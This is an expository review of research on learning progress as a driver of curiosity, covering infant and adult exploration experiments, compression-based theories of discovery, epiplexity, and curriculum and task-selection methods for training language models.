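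The ideal learner may also be a poor model of a particular infant. It starts each sequence knowing nothing. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* proposes that infants, by contrast, learn over successive sequences that the first few events are the most useful, and give later ones less weight. If so, the ideal learner would overestimate how much these infants gain from late events.

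### Information that infants may need again

Another theory starts from Hunter and Ames's 1988 proposal that infants who see a picture repeatedly first come to prefer it to a new one, and later prefer the new one. Information gain can't explain the early preference for the familiar picture, because each additional look teaches the infant less on average than the one before.

Karni, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, explain it by multiplying two quantities:

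value of looking = information gain × expected number of future encounters

An infant who keeps seeing a picture has more reason to expect it again, so what she learns about it is more likely to be useful. Suppose there are ten possible pictures, and over four looks the infant's estimate of the chance that she will see this one next rises from 10% to 18%, 25% and 31%. If the information gain falls from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, multiplying the chance by the gain gives values of about 0.10, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.06 for the four looks, so her interest rises before it falls.

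Karni and colleagues present no new data, and they cite some studies that found an early preference for familiar pictures and some that didn't. Even a reliable preference wouldn't rule out that infants follow learning progress, defined as falling error. If infants learn slowly at first and then faster, their progress will also rise before it falls.

### Hide and seek

Early studies of adults did not support the hypothesis. In one, people chose freely among 64 games and rated how much they had improved and how much they expected to improve. Their ratings were unrelated to what they played next. They generally moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they hadn't tried. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people may be bad at judging their own progress, and so calculates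 it from participants' guesses instead.

Fifty-five participants guessed where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a long hedge. One character's position varied a lot around a fairly stable average. Another stayed close to its average position, but that average often changed. The third was between the other two in both respects. Participants received no reward for guessing correctly and could switch characters whenever they liked.

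Poli and colleagues used a learning model to estimate how far off each prediction would be. They defined progress as the previous error minus the current one. When progress was one standard deviation higher, people were about 12% less likely to switch at that moment. Novelty had no clear effect on when people switched, but it affected which character they chose next more than expected progress did. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

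The analysis therefore separates progress from novelty, but not from a simple dislike of large errors. Suppose a character moves to a new hiding place, and a player who had been missing by 5 centimetres now misses by 40. By this definition, her progress is −35. If she then switches characters, she may be responding to the loss of progress or just to the bad miss. The researchers' analysis of switching accounted for novelty and time, but not for the size of the latest error.

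In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same researchers report similar results from a touchscreen game with 102 children. The children preferred activities that were newer and offered more learning progress, and those more interested in progress tended to learn better.

### Progress before the first success

Someone trying every combination on a lock makes no visible progress until it opens, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to try. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people follow this hidden progress. The 175 participants played alchemists who could choose among six potions, each made by adding two or four ingredients in the right order. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion had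 24. After each attempt, players learned only whether it had worked.

Until a player found the recipe, the researchers calculated a "latent learning progress" score:

score = 1 − (recipes tried / possible recipes)

After six different failed attempts at a two-ingredient potion, the score has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the player's success rate is still zero. When she first succeeds, the score immediately drops to zero, because the recipe never changes. Molinaro and colleagues calculated observed progress from changes in the difference between each result and the player's expected success. This measure starts only at the first success and levels off gradually as she repeats it. The game therefore lets researchers tell the two measures apart both before and after the player finds the recipe.

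All the models included the player's success rate at each potion. The model that added the latent score best explained the choices of about 63% of players. A model that also included a preference for potions with related recipes best explained 22%, and the one that added observed progress 12%. On average, players favoured potions with low success rates and few untried recipes. Many kept working on one potion until they had solved it, which could make them seem to prefer potions with few recipes left, but the results held when the researchers allowed for a tendency to repeat the last choice.

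However, the latent score measures how much searching remains rather than how fast that amount shrinks. Each new failure rules out one twelfth of the recipes for a two-ingredient potion, whether it is the player's first attempt or her tenth. A player guided by the rate of progress would be equally keen on both attempts, while one who prefers goals she is close to reaching would be keener on the tenth. The results fit this preference at least as well as they fit learning progress in its usual sense.

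### Inferring progress from choices

In all these experiments, researchers infer a person's progress using a model of how that person learns. People can learn a lot without their success rate changing. For example, a player in the monster game might rule out three wrong rules before her guesses improve, and Ten and colleagues' formula would show no real progress during that time.

The studies also disagree about how to count worsening performance. Ten and colleagues used the absolute change, so a falling success rate counted as progress, while the hide-and-seek study with adults counted rising errors as negative progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for the absolute change, citing results from machine learning, and call for experiments to distinguish the definitions. A character that moves to a new hiding place would be a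 good test, because a player who follows the absolute change should stay with it, while one who follows the signed change should leave. In the hide-and-seek study, people were more likely to leave the more their errors had grown, which favours the signed version unless they were just reacting to a bad miss.

People may also choose an activity for reasons other than learning. Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, found that video game players preferred levels of intermediate difficulty, as a learning-progress account would suggest. But players also liked levels about as hard as they had expected, and were motivated by the chance to achieve something. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that group averages can hide differences between people. An average progress weight near zero in the monster game could come from a mixture of people who seek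 progress and people who avoid it.

None of these experiments changed people's progress while keeping their practice and current success rate the same. Researchers could do this with two guessing games that have no correct answers, by controlling how often they tell players they are right. One game's success rate would rise from 50% to 70% and the other's would stay at 70%, like the two card games. If players then preferred the game at which they seemed to be improving, neither its familiarity nor its current difficulty could explain the choice.

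## Can an agent tell in advance where it will learn?

The woman with two card games can compare her progress at them because she has already played both, but she can't use that comparison to decide whether to take up chess. Every measure of learning progress described so far has this limit, since an agent has to spend time on an activity before it can measure what it learned. The IAC robot could expect a region's recent progress to continue, which works while progress changes slowly, but it had no record of progress for an activity it had never tried.

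Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that the problem is most serious for agents that create their own training material. A language model can write far more practice problems than it has the compute to train on, so it has to choose among them before it can measure what it would learn from each. Training on everything would also be risky, because models that repeatedly train on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse, which is known as model collapse.

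### Why progress is hard to predict

An agent could learn to forecast where it will make progress. Schmidhuber's 1991 controller did this to some extent, since it used Q-learning with progress as the reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why such forecasts are hard to learn.

One difficulty is that the progress an agent can make on something changes as it learns. A melody that yields a lot of progress today may yield none next week, so a predictor trained on this week's results will recommend melodies the agent already knows.

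Examples also take a lot of training to collect. The agent may have to complete a whole training run to find out how much it would learn from a new task, and that run gives the predictor only one example. MAGELLAN reduces the training needed by sharing results among related goals, but it estimates recent progress rather than future progress.

Finally, it is hard to tell which training samples improved a network. If the network's loss falls after it trains on 1,000 images, any of them might have helped. Retraining the network without each image in turn would take 1,000 more runs.

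### Planning for information

An agent with explicit beliefs can avoid these problems in principle, because it can calculate what it expects to learn. Before acting, it considers each possible observation, works out how far that observation would move its beliefs, and averages the results according to how likely it thinks each observation is. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, extend this calculation to a sequence of actions. With τ actions left:

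value of an action = its expected information gain + average over outcomes of (value of the best next action, with τ − 1 actions left)

The second term lets the agent take an action that teaches it little but leads somewhere informative. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value gains the most information on average over its lifetime.

They also point out that information gains, unlike ordinary rewards, add up only on average. When the agent in the second section tossed a coin and saw heads, it gained 0.193 nats. If the next toss lands tails, its beliefs move by another 0.265 nats, but they end up only 0.125 nats from where they started, because the tail cancels much of the evidence from the head. The agent can add expected gains when it plans ahead, but adding the gains it has already made can greatly overstate how much it has learned.

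The cost of the ideal plan makes it impractical. For each action, the agent has to consider every observation that might follow, then every action after that, and so on. The number of combinations is:

(number of possible observations × number of actions)^τ

Sun and colleagues tested their ideas in a small world with 60 states and two actions. Looking ten steps ahead in this world would mean considering about 6 × 10^20 combinations, and looking 50 steps ahead would mean considering about 10^104.

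Sun and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which the agent plans as if its beliefs would stay the same until the plan ends. The agent then needs only a table of states and actions, and the planning time grows polynomially with the size of the table. The approximation is inaccurate at first, because the agent counts the same expected gain again each time the plan returns to a state. But the agent makes a new plan after every step, and they prove that the error shrinks as the agent gains experience, provided it can get from any state to any other.

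Their test world had five states at each end whose transitions were random, joined by a corridor of 50 predictable states. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, a Q-learning agent rewarded for immediate information gain never left the end where it started. After a few attempts, it had learned everything about the first steps of the corridor and had no reason to go further. An agent that moved at random had trouble getting through the corridor. The planning agent travelled back and forth between the ends and learned fastest, especially early on.

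The ideal planner is assumed to update its beliefs perfectly and instantly, so it can learn more only by observing more. A real agent can also learn more by working longer on data it already has, and it needs to predict whether that will help.

### Discoveries as drops in a curve

Herrmann and Schmidhuber study this second kind of forecast by adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity:

K^r(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps

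A program that stores the first million binary digits of π and prints them is about a million bits long and runs quickly. A program that calculates the digits might need only a few thousand bits, but it takes longer. If we plot the length of the shortest program against the time allowed, the curve stays near a million bits until there is enough time to calculate π, then drops to a few thousand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call such a curve a complexity–runtime profile and treat each drop as a discovery.

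One way to test whether a new object is interesting to a particular agent is to append it to the agent's compressed history and look at the profile of the two together. If the object is random, it adds bits that no amount of computation can remove. If it has a pattern unrelated to that history, the profile drops, but the agent learns nothing about its past. An object is most interesting when it helps explain the history or the history helps explain it. The agent can see the profile only up to the amount of computation it has already done, so it has to guess whether the profile will drop again.

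The theory answers this by splitting each description into a model, which narrows down the possibilities, and an index, which picks out the actual data from those that remain. One more bit of the data can always be added to the model. This halves the remaining possibilities and shortens the index by one bit, so the total length stays the same. A discovery shortens the index by more than it lengthens the model, so the total length falls.

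Suppose the agent's best description of a string takes 100 bits: 20 for the model and 80 for the index. It has since considered all models of up to 29 bits without another discovery. The stagnation length is the smallest model size it hasn't considered minus the size of the last useful model, which here is 30 − 20 = 10 bits.

The chance of another discovery depends on which strings are likely in the first place. The Length Prior gives all strings of the same length the same probability, as if a monkey had typed them. The proof for this prior is a matter of counting:

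1. An earlier theorem by Vereshchagin and Shen implies that about 2^(k − m) strings have a best description of k bits with an m-bit model. The other k − m bits are noise and can take any values.
2. If the agent has already made its last discovery, then k is 100 and m is 20, so there are about 2^80 such strings.
3. If another discovery is still to come, m will be at least 30 and k will be less than 100. Adding up 2^(k − m) over all these cases gives about 2^71 strings.
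4. All these strings are equally likely, so the odds of another discovery are 2^71 to 2^80, or 1 to 512.

Each further bit of stagnation halves these odds. For most of the 2^71 strings, the next discovery also comes almost immediately and saves only a bit or two.

The Algorithmic Prior assumes that the monkey types programs instead of strings, so strings with short programs are more likely. This makes large hidden regularities more common. Applying the formulas to the same string gives:

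| | Length Prior | Algorithmic Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another discovery after 10 bits of stagnation | 0.2% | 12% |
| Chance after 20 bits of stagnation | 0.0002% | 0.01% |
| Average saving if there is one, after 10 bits | 2 bits | 35 bits |

After ten bits of stagnation, an agent that assumes the Algorithmic Prior expects about a thousand times as much further compression as one that assumes the Length Prior. The Speed Prior also penalises programs with long run times. It makes the chance of another discovery practically zero, because any program the agent hasn't yet found would have to run for an extremely long time.

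Under the first two priors, the recency of the last discovery matters far more than the size or number of past discoveries. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with practical methods such as MAGELLAN, which mainly use the size of recent progress. An agent following their result would choose a puzzle that has just yielded a small insight over one that yielded a large insight long ago.

The theorem is less precise than the figures in the table suggest. It allows an error factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 bits, a factor of 1,000 would cancel ten bits of stagnation, so the result is informative only when stagnation is much longer than that. The theory also converts a model size of t bits into running time using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps a t-bit program can take before it halts and grows faster than any computable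 function. Ten bits of stagnation can therefore mean far more computation than any physical machine could perform, so a week of training without progress barely counts as stagnation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that these running times are mostly unrealistic and partly explain why the Speed Prior is so pessimistic.

### Running every short program

Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested whether the pattern holds at realistic running times by running every program up to a certain size, for up to 100,000 steps each, in three very different systems.

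| System | How it works | Programs tested | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-tag | Removes two symbols from the front of a word and adds others to the end, depending on the first | Sets of rules with a total length of up to 13 | 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a ring of 512 cells, each according to its own state and its two neighbours' | Starting patterns of up to 25 cells | 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Runs programs in a language with very few instructions | Up to 11 instructions | 2.3 billion |

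The researchers could plot an output's profile when several programs of different lengths and running times produced it. At various points along each profile, they compared the time since the last drop with the compression still to come. In all three systems, the average remaining progress fell towards zero as the time since the last drop grew. Progress was easiest to predict under the Algorithmic Prior. Results under the Speed Prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

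These tests support the result about recency without relying on the Busy Beaver function. But the time limit may exaggerate the effect, because it excludes discoveries that take more than 100,000 steps. The researchers also weighted the outputs by the three priors, so the tests don't show which prior, if any, describes the data a robot or language model will encounter.

The choice of prior matters a great deal. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that nature is richer than their priors assume, with each discovery about the weather or a living thing raising new puzzles. If so, a long history of progress would be a better sign of future progress than the most recent step. They warn in *Position* (2026), an earlier version of the argument, that artificial data may lack this depth. A model might learn quickly from its own practice problems at first, then have nothing more to learn from them.

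One could also object that an agent should consider what an object is, not only its own past progress on it. Before working on either, a mathematician expects to learn more from an unfamiliar proof than from a page of random digits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that using such knowledge amounts to choosing a better prior. That is a fair answer, but it means an experienced agent's forecasts may depend more on what it knows about the subject than on the shape of its learning curve.

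### From short programs to neural networks

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest treating a network's training as a profile, where training steps are the running time and the bits needed for the network and its data are the description length. A language model's reasoning can be treated the same way, with each written step counting as further computation. They assume that a well-tuned system stays close to the theoretical curve, but don't test this on any network.

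The assumption is strong. A profile records the best program for each time limit, but training follows a single path and may miss that program. A network may also stay on a long plateau before it suddenly learns, and an agent that judged it only by recent progress would give up too early.

Another difficulty is that K^r(x) limits how long a program can run, but not how long it takes to find the program. For example, a pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. The generator and seed together form a short, fast program for the string, so the string's profile drops early, even though an agent without the seed has no practical way to find that program.

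Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that avoids this problem. They consider a random source of data instead of a single string, and look for the program P that predicts the source best within a time limit T. The best program minimises:

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. Because the seed changes each time, no short, fast program can predict the output much better than guessing.

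### The area under a learning curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how much worse the network did on each new example than it would have done after training:

estimated epiplexity = sum over examples of (loss when first seen − loss under the final network)

This is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the losses on five examples are 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits, and the final network would need 4 bits for each, the area is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits. Static would keep the loss at 8 throughout, so the area would be zero. The area also equals the total compression progress an agent would make during the run if it counted the network's description as a fixed number of bits.

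Two curves can have the same total drop but different areas. Losses of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 4 have an area of only 4 bits, because the network learned everything from one example. A slower fall can mean that there was more to learn or that the learning rate was poorly chosen, so Finzi and colleagues tune the training first. They describe the method as a rough estimate because it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length exists and runs within the time limit. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data generated by another, is usually two to ten times slower. It typically gives lower estimates but ranks data similarly.

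The test of this idea used rows of 64 cells that update by simple rules like Rule 110. Language models received a random starting row and had to predict the row after 48 updates.

| Rule | What happened during training | Epiplexity | Remaining randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss didn't improve | Low | High |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

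The three rules are equally short and deterministic, but they behave much like the clock, the static and the melody. Rule 30 looks random to the models only because they can't do enough computation to predict it.

Another experiment with Rule 54 produced a sudden drop like those in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's profiles. One kind of network predicted the final row directly and improved gradually as it learned more patterns. A second kind, which could work through the updates one by one, did worse until its computing budget reached a certain level. The description length then dropped abruptly, probably because the network had learned to apply the simple rule itself. An agent that compared the two networks just below this level would have chosen the wrong one. Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon with natural data.

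The area under the curve is known only after training, but an agent can try to extend the curve. Jiang and colleagues developed a method that fits curves to the loss on different parts of a language model's training data and favours the parts where loss is falling faster. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on later tests than one trained on the standard mixture. Finzi and colleagues found that the chosen data also had higher estimated epiplexity. They also made longer-range forecasts from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more data and larger networks. For a trillion tokens, they estimate that text has the most epiplexity and images the least. Such forecasts assume smooth curves, so they would miss an abrupt drop like the one with Rule 54.

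High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting the final position before the moves made the data harder to predict and raised its epiplexity. The resulting models were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

### Asking a language model

All these forecasts start from a learning curve, which an untried task doesn't have. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead ask a language model which tasks a person would find interesting, reasoning that people have written a great deal about what is worth learning.

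Their agent first gives each task a weight based on its recent learning progress. The language model then receives a description of the environment and a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and labels each of the other tasks interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. A boring task with ten times the progress of an interesting one would get a hundredth of the interesting task's weight.

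Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring variations, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. An agent that used both learning progress and GPT-3's judgments of which tasks were interesting did better than one that used learning progress alone and one that chose tasks uniformly at random. Learning progress can't rule out the boring variations, because the agent can improve at them.

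However, the test suits the method, because the researchers had decided in advance that repeating a task with a different number was boring. Whether such repetition is boring depends on the goal. In the Craftax experiments by Pappalardo and colleagues, the best agent prepared to collect 64 pieces of wood by collecting smaller amounts.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a language model invents and writes as code. The archive of earlier tasks is too large to process at once, so the model invents each task from a few related ones. Each new task is then checked against the most similar ones in the archive and kept only if it is interesting enough.

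Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this approach works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. People and artificial agents learn in different ways and start with different knowledge, so an agent may not learn from the same things a person does. A language model also has no special insight into the limits of its own knowledge, and human writing offers little guidance in fields that people haven't explored.

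In *OMNI*, the system that judges tasks is also separate from the one that learns them. GPT-3, which does the judging, has information about which tasks the agent does well, but not about what the agent's network could learn next. Its judgement is most useful for a task the agent has never tried, because there is no learning curve yet. Once the agent has practised the task for a while, the agent's own results are better evidence of what it can learn, and they should be able to override GPT-3's judgement. *OMNI* makes this difficult, because a task that GPT-3 has wrongly called boring keeps only a thousandth of its weight, however fast the agent improves.

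## How do errors in measuring progress misdirect attention?

An agent can use its own results to correct a wrong guess about where it will learn, but only if it measures them well. If it mixes results from unlike activities, such as gripping and head-turning, it will measure progress that hasn't happened. Chance, long plateaus, the choice of units and a badly tuned learner can still mislead an agent that measures each activity separately.

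### Lucky streaks

Suppose a robot plays ten guessing games in which every answer is a coin toss, so it can't improve at any of them. It plays 100 rounds of each game and subtracts its success rate in the first 50 rounds from its success rate in the last 50. This difference has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

The measured progress for any one game averages zero, but the robot picks the game with the largest estimate. The largest of ten independent values from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the game it picks will seem to have improved by about 15 points. If the robot ignores the sign of each change, the largest of the ten changes averages about 19 points.

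These false gains can hide a real one. If the robot adds an eleventh game, and its true success rate at that game rises by 10 percentage points from the first half to the second, that game will have the largest estimated gain only about a third of the time.

When the robot picks one of the ten random games for its apparent gain, about half of that gain comes from bad luck in the early rounds and half from good luck in the later ones. The game's latest success rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and over the next 50 rounds the robot will typically measure a loss of 8 points. A robot that follows signed progress will then leave the game, but one that follows absolute progress will count the loss as further progress and may stay. This is a drawback of using absolute values to detect forgetting.

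The most direct remedy is more data. With 450 rounds in each average, the luckiest random game would seem to improve by only 5 points, and the robot would pick the improving game about 90% of the time. But it would have to play each game 900 times, and by then it might have learned all it could from the improving one. Fitting a straight line to all the results needs no extra rounds. If success rises steadily, this reduces the standard error by about 13% compared with subtracting one average from the other. Pappalardo and colleagues list two other common remedies. An agent can re-test every task in each round, which takes extra attempts, or choose some tasks at random, which wastes some practice.

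Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, combined several remedies to choose training tasks for language models. They started with the payoff that Chen and colleagues had used, the average size of the advantages, which doesn't show whether the model is improving. PAC adjusts it for progress:

payoff = (1 + progress) × average size of advantages

To calculate progress, PAC fits a line to each task's average reward over the last 16 training steps. It then divides each slope by the sum of the absolute values of all the tasks' slopes. The result always lies between −1 and 1, so a noisy slope can at most double a task's payoff or reduce it to zero. For the first 50 steps, PAC chooses tasks uniformly at random while it collects data. After that it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the range of plausible payoffs for each task and picks the task with the highest value. A task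 with little data has a wide range, so it still gets chosen sometimes.

Yu and colleagues tested PAC on a model with 7 billion parameters that practised mathematics, programming and logic puzzles:

| How the tasks were chosen | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.7 |
| Progress without the size of the advantages | 50.2 |
| Both signals, without Thompson sampling | 49.6 |
| Size of the advantages without progress | 47.2 |
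| Uniformly at random | 43.5 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the second result to unreliable slopes on tasks where the model improves slowly, such as the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The model scored 12.8% there with progress alone and 16.3% with the full method, but the difference is only about one problem out of 30. The scores without progress are identical on all five tests to those reported for Chen and colleagues' method, even though that method samples tasks differently. Both sets of scores may therefore come from the same runs.

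### How long should the window be?

Suppose a robot's success rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, and the robot compares its last 50 attempts with the 50 before them. The true difference is 5 points, but the standard error is 10. If it compares blocks of 200 attempts instead, the true difference is 20 points and the standard error is 5. Using four times as much data therefore makes the difference eight times as large relative to the standard error.

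The longer window is slower to react. After the robot stops improving, it still measures some progress until both blocks contain only attempts made after that point. That takes 100 attempts with the short window and 400 with the long one, although learning the whole skill takes only 1,000. Kim and colleagues make the same trade-off in γ-progress when they choose how slowly the old model changes.

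Yu and colleagues varied PAC's window for a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on puzzles harder than those it had practised:

| Window (training steps) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 30.2 |
| 32 | 29.6 |
| 64 | 27.1 |
| 128 | 24.4 |
| 256 | 24.0 |

Choosing tasks at random scored 25.5%, so a badly chosen window eliminated the method's entire benefit. PAC also averages the advantages over this window, so not all of the effect comes from the slopes.

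The best window length depends on how quickly the agent learns and how noisy its results are, and both change during training. For this reason, the bandit that Schaul and colleagues used for Atari games adjusts its window. They also found that choosing a way of exploring by its scores in the first tenth of training often led to much worse final performance than the best choice did.

### Plateaus

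No window helps if an agent's results don't improve at all until long after it starts practising. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) documented an extreme case in *Grokking*. They trained a small network on division in a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 numbers, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, one more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of all possible questions.

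The network answered nearly all of its training questions correctly within 1,000 training steps. On the other half of the questions, which it hadn't been trained on, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

An agent that tracked its success rate on the unseen questions would have measured no progress for about 100,000 steps. If it had tracked its loss instead, it would have measured negative progress for most of that time, because the loss on those questions rose from about step 100 to step 100,000. Herrmann and Schmidhuber found that further discoveries become less likely as stagnation continues, which would also favour leaving the task. An agent that followed the absolute change in loss might have stayed, but it might equally have stayed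 with a task at which it was only getting worse.

Waiting isn't a safe rule either. For x³ + xy² + y, another formula that Power and colleagues tried, the network didn't generalise within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the questions. For a long time, an agent couldn't distinguish this case from one where the network eventually generalises, because both would show perfect answers to the training questions and poor answers to the rest.

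Power and colleagues chose the settings for the division example to show how late generalisation can begin. They found long delays mainly when the network had barely enough data. With more data, performance on the training and unseen questions tended to rise together. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that researchers have produced grokking on other kinds of data only by starting the network with much larger weights than usual.

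Plateaus also occur when language models learn from all-or-nothing rewards. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs for an unfamiliar puzzle game. The original model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, so rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers therefore first rewarded the fraction of tests each program passed, then rewarded only programs that passed them all. After this change, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, before its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A 16-step window like PAC's would have covered less than 4% of this plateau.

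One remedy is to add tasks of intermediate difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified language model learning to carry out long chains of steps. If the training problems increase gradually in length, the model can start to learn each length while it is still improving on the one before. If the next problems are many times longer, the model's rewards stall for a long time and then jump. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

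Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, started with a path-finding task that their model initially never solved. Rewards for partial progress and for variety didn't help, but adding easier examples eventually let the model solve the original task. Partial credit may have worked for Sun and colleagues because program tests gave their model a useful signal from the start. Both remedies take up training time, and someone has to supply the easier tasks or a way to award partial credit.

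An agent could also look for progress inside its network. *ILDR* (2026) tries to detect grokking early from the geometry of a network's internal representations, which continue to reorganise while its results look flat. An agent using this signal would have to examine its network repeatedly and need evidence that the same internal changes predict success on other tasks.

### Choosing the units

Suppose a robot is learning to predict where a thrown ball will land and where a pushed cup will stop. The standard deviation of its errors falls from 40 to 30 centimetres for the ball and from 2 to 1 for the cup. The table assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the robot has recorded 100 throws and 20 pushes.

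| Measure of progress | Ball | Cup | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in error | 10 cm | 1 cm | Ball |
| Fall in the natural logarithm of the error | 0.29 | 0.69 | Cup |
| Bits saved on all recordings | 42 | 20 | Ball |
| Rise in success rate, if a prediction must be within 35 cm | 14 points | 0 points | Ball |
| Rise in success rate, if a prediction must be within 1 cm | 0.7 points | 30 points | Cup |

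The robot's learning is the same in every row. It saves more bits per recording on the cup than on the ball, because the saving is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new one. The total saving is larger for the ball only because the robot has recorded five times as many throws.

A designer can't choose the right measure from the errors alone, because it depends on how much accuracy the task requires. The robot may need to be accurate only to within 35 centimetres to catch the ball in a wide net, but to within one centimetre to set the cup on a narrow shelf. If the designer knows the task, success at the required accuracy is the most relevant measure. If not, progress measured in logarithms or bits at least lets an agent compare different sensors, because it stays the same when centimetres are changed to metres. But the agent may then pursue improvements too small to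 matter, as it may with LPM's logarithmic reward.

Success rates can also make progress look like a plateau. Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and passes each independently with the same probability. If this probability rises from 20% to 50%, the chance of passing all ten rises only from almost zero to 0.1%. That chance reaches 11% when the probability for each test is 80%, and 60% when it is 95%. An agent that counted only complete successes would miss most of the early improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that measures with a threshold can produce apparent jumps in ability.

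This can't fully explain plateaus. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, training on partial credit raised the fraction of tests passed at first, but that fraction levelled off after about 100 steps, while the model still solved almost no puzzles completely. In the division experiment, the loss has no threshold, yet it got worse for most of the plateau.

A finer measure can still reduce noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares ways of scoring language models and finds that, on almost all tasks, the number of bits needed per byte of text gives a clearer signal than measures such as accuracy. Averaging scores over the course of training also made it easier to tell early which model would turn out better. But a model can assign a higher probability to a correct answer and still never write it, so an agent that measures its progress in bits should also check whether it can do the task.

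### When the learner is badly tuned

The same data can look learnable or hopeless depending on how the agent learns. Power and colleagues had to set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, within a factor of about ten for their network to generalise in the time allowed. Weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds in a simple model that the initial weights, this kind of shrinking, the strength of the pattern and the amount of data all affect whether and when grokking occurs. An agent with poor settings could therefore give up on a division table as if it were random noise.

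A badly tuned learner can also make random noise look informative. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards for an agent that had to predict several numbers but could observe only one at a time. In the simplest test, one number was constant, two varied randomly around zero, and one drifted slowly. The agent should learn the constant and the two averages, then spend most of its time on the drifting number, because only that prediction keeps going out of date.

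A separate learner predicted each number and updated its prediction after every observation:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (observed number − old prediction)

Here α is the learning rate. One of the rewards, Weight Change, is the size of this update. Suppose α is fixed at 0.25 and the agent observes a single number at every step. With the variances that Linke and colleagues used, the average update is about 0.21 for a random number and 0.10 for the drifting one. The agent gets about twice as much reward from noise because its learner never stops adjusting to it. In the experiment, Weight Change drew the agent to the random numbers when the learning rates were fixed.

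They also tested a version of the IAC robots' measure, based on the absolute change in average error. With fixed learning rates, only one of the 12 window settings led to sensible choices. The agent chose better when its learners were slower, but its predictions were worse. In a second test, the numbers' behaviour changed partway through. With α at about 0.008, the agent chose sensibly but had an average error of 0.65. With α at 0.25, it divided its time evenly but had an average error of only 0.30. A designer who judged the reward only by the agent's choices would have preferred the system with the larger error.

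Linke and colleagues then used Autostep to let each learner adjust its own learning rate, α. If successive errors mostly have the same sign, the prediction is lagging behind its target and Autostep raises α. If the signs alternate, the learner is probably fitting noise and Autostep lowers α. When the target is a random number and α falls to 0.01, the average update falls from 0.21 to about 0.008, so Weight Change no longer gives the agent much reward for watching that target.

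In the first test, errors fell to about half their fixed-rate levels across the rewards. Weight Change now had the lowest error, at 0.108, followed closely by two other rewards at 0.109 and 0.110. Rewarding the absolute change in error produced an error of 0.124 and led the agent to divide its time almost evenly, whatever the window. In a harder test with eight numbers, Weight Change did better than random choice and every other reward.

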